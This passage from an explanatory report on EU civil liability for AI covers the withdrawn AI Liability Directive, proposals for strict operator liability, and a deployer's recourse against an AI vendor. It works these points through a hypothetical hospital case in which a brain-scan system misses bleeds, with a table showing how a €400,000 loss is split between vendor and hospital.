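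The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. As the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explain, it would have applied if the claimant proved that someone had breached a relevant duty and if a link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. For deployers of high-risk systems, according to Hogan Lovells' *New presumption of causal link relating to AI systems*, the claimant would have had to prove either that the deployer had not used, monitored or suspended the system as required, or that it had fed in irrelevant data under its control.

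Neither condition mentions the duty to assign competent and well-supported overseers, so the retailer's 60-second reviews would have counted only if they also breached the instructions for use. The proposal also excluded cases in which the AI only advised and a human made the decision. Wilson and colleagues criticise this exclusion. A retailer could have used it to argue that its recruiter's approval put the case outside the directive.

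The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Some observers suspected American pressure, since Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal was in difficulty before then. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal "premature and unnecessary" and that the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

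Members of the Parliament reopened the dispute in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability legislation, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

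That defence is weak for rejected applicants and borrowers, because the AI Act does not compensate them and the Product Liability Directive excludes their usual losses. But the withdrawn proposal would have helped them less than its supporters suggest, because it would not have changed which losses national law compensates and because a human formally makes many of the decisions the AI Act regulates.

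In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) opposes both withdrawing the proposal and keeping it unchanged. Bertolini warns that withdrawal would lead to conflicting national rules, but considers the unchanged proposal even worse, because courts would probably avoid such a complicated law while its existence blocked a better one.

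Bertolini would instead make a single operator, whoever controls a high-risk system and benefits economically from it, strictly liable for the harm it causes. He accepts that the rule could refer to the provider and the deployer instead. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, and the operator could insure the risk and share the cost with others in the supply chain. Most businesses that answered the Commission's earlier consultation considered strict liability disproportionate. Strict liability would suit an injured patient well, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether it covered the loss of a job or loan.

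### Recovering the money from the provider

The vendor's mistakes may not excuse a deployer from paying compensation, but they can entitle it to recover money from the vendor. Such a claim by one responsible party against another is called recourse. Article 14 of the Product Liability Directive provides for recourse only between "economic operators", such as manufacturers and importers. An ordinary deployer is not an economic operator, so it must rely on its contract and national law. For data protection claims, Article 82(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation that paid in full recover, from each other organisation liable for the same damage, that organisation's share.

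The deployer might also take over the injured person's claim. Article 5(2) of the Product Liability Directive lets anyone who has acquired the injured person's rights by law or contract bring a claim. A hospital that compensates a patient could therefore ask her to assign her claim to it, and might then benefit from the Directive's presumptions about defects.

A deployer's claim against the vendor will succeed or fail largely on the records it keeps under Article 26. Logs can show what the system produced and which version was running. Monitoring records can show when errors began and how soon the deployer told the vendor. The vendor's most likely defence is that the customer misused the product, which the deployer can answer with proof that staff followed the instructions for use. A patient may sue years after the error, so a hospital that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum may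 lose the evidence it needs against the vendor.

Contracts can also determine who bears the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree not to seek recourse against that company. None of these terms can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

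### A hospital and a vendor that were both at fault

Suppose a hospital in 2029 uses a system, first sold in late 2028, that marks brain scans as "clear" or "suspicious". An update makes it miss small bleeds on images from an older type of scanner, a type the vendor left out of its tests. The instructions require radiologists to read each scan before they see the result. To save time, the hospital shows them the result first and allows 20 seconds for scans marked "clear". A radiologist wrongly confirms a "clear" result, and the patient goes home with a bleed that leaves her unable to work and causes her a loss of €400,000.

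She has a good claim against the vendor, because the vendor's own update made the system unsafe. Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, the hospital's mistakes do not reduce what the vendor owes her. The vendor could argue that the hospital ignored the instructions, but taking shortcuts in a busy hospital is probably foreseeable misuse.

She also has a good claim against the hospital under contract or fault liability. The hospital departed from the instructions and gave its radiologist too little time, so it probably breached Article 26(1) and (2). Its best argument would be that a careful radiologist might have missed the bleed too.

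If both are liable for the whole loss, as they would be under German law, she can recover the €400,000 from either, but only once. Suppose a court would then assign 60% of the loss to the vendor and 40% to the hospital. If the contract caps all the hospital's claims against the vendor at €50,000 and the cap is valid, the final result depends on whom she sues:

| Situation | Vendor bears | Hospital bears |
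|---|---|---|
| No cap, whomever she sues | €240,000 | €160,000 |
| Cap, and she sues the vendor | €240,000 | €160,000 |
| Cap, and she sues the hospital | €50,000 | €350,000 |

The hospital could try to avoid the cap by taking over the patient's claim. The vendor would answer that the cap the hospital agreed to also covers that claim. The Product Liability Directive forbids such limits only "in relation to the injured person", so it does not clearly settle whether the cap would apply.

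The 60/40 split would also change with the evidence. If the hospital's monthly figures had shown missed bleeds doubling after the update and the hospital had kept using the system for three months, a court could place most of the loss on the hospital because it should have suspended the system. If the radiologist had read the scan first, with enough time, and still reasonably missed the bleed, the hospital might owe the patient nothing. If it had already paid her a settlement, it would have a strong case for recovering the full amount from the vendor, subject to the cap.
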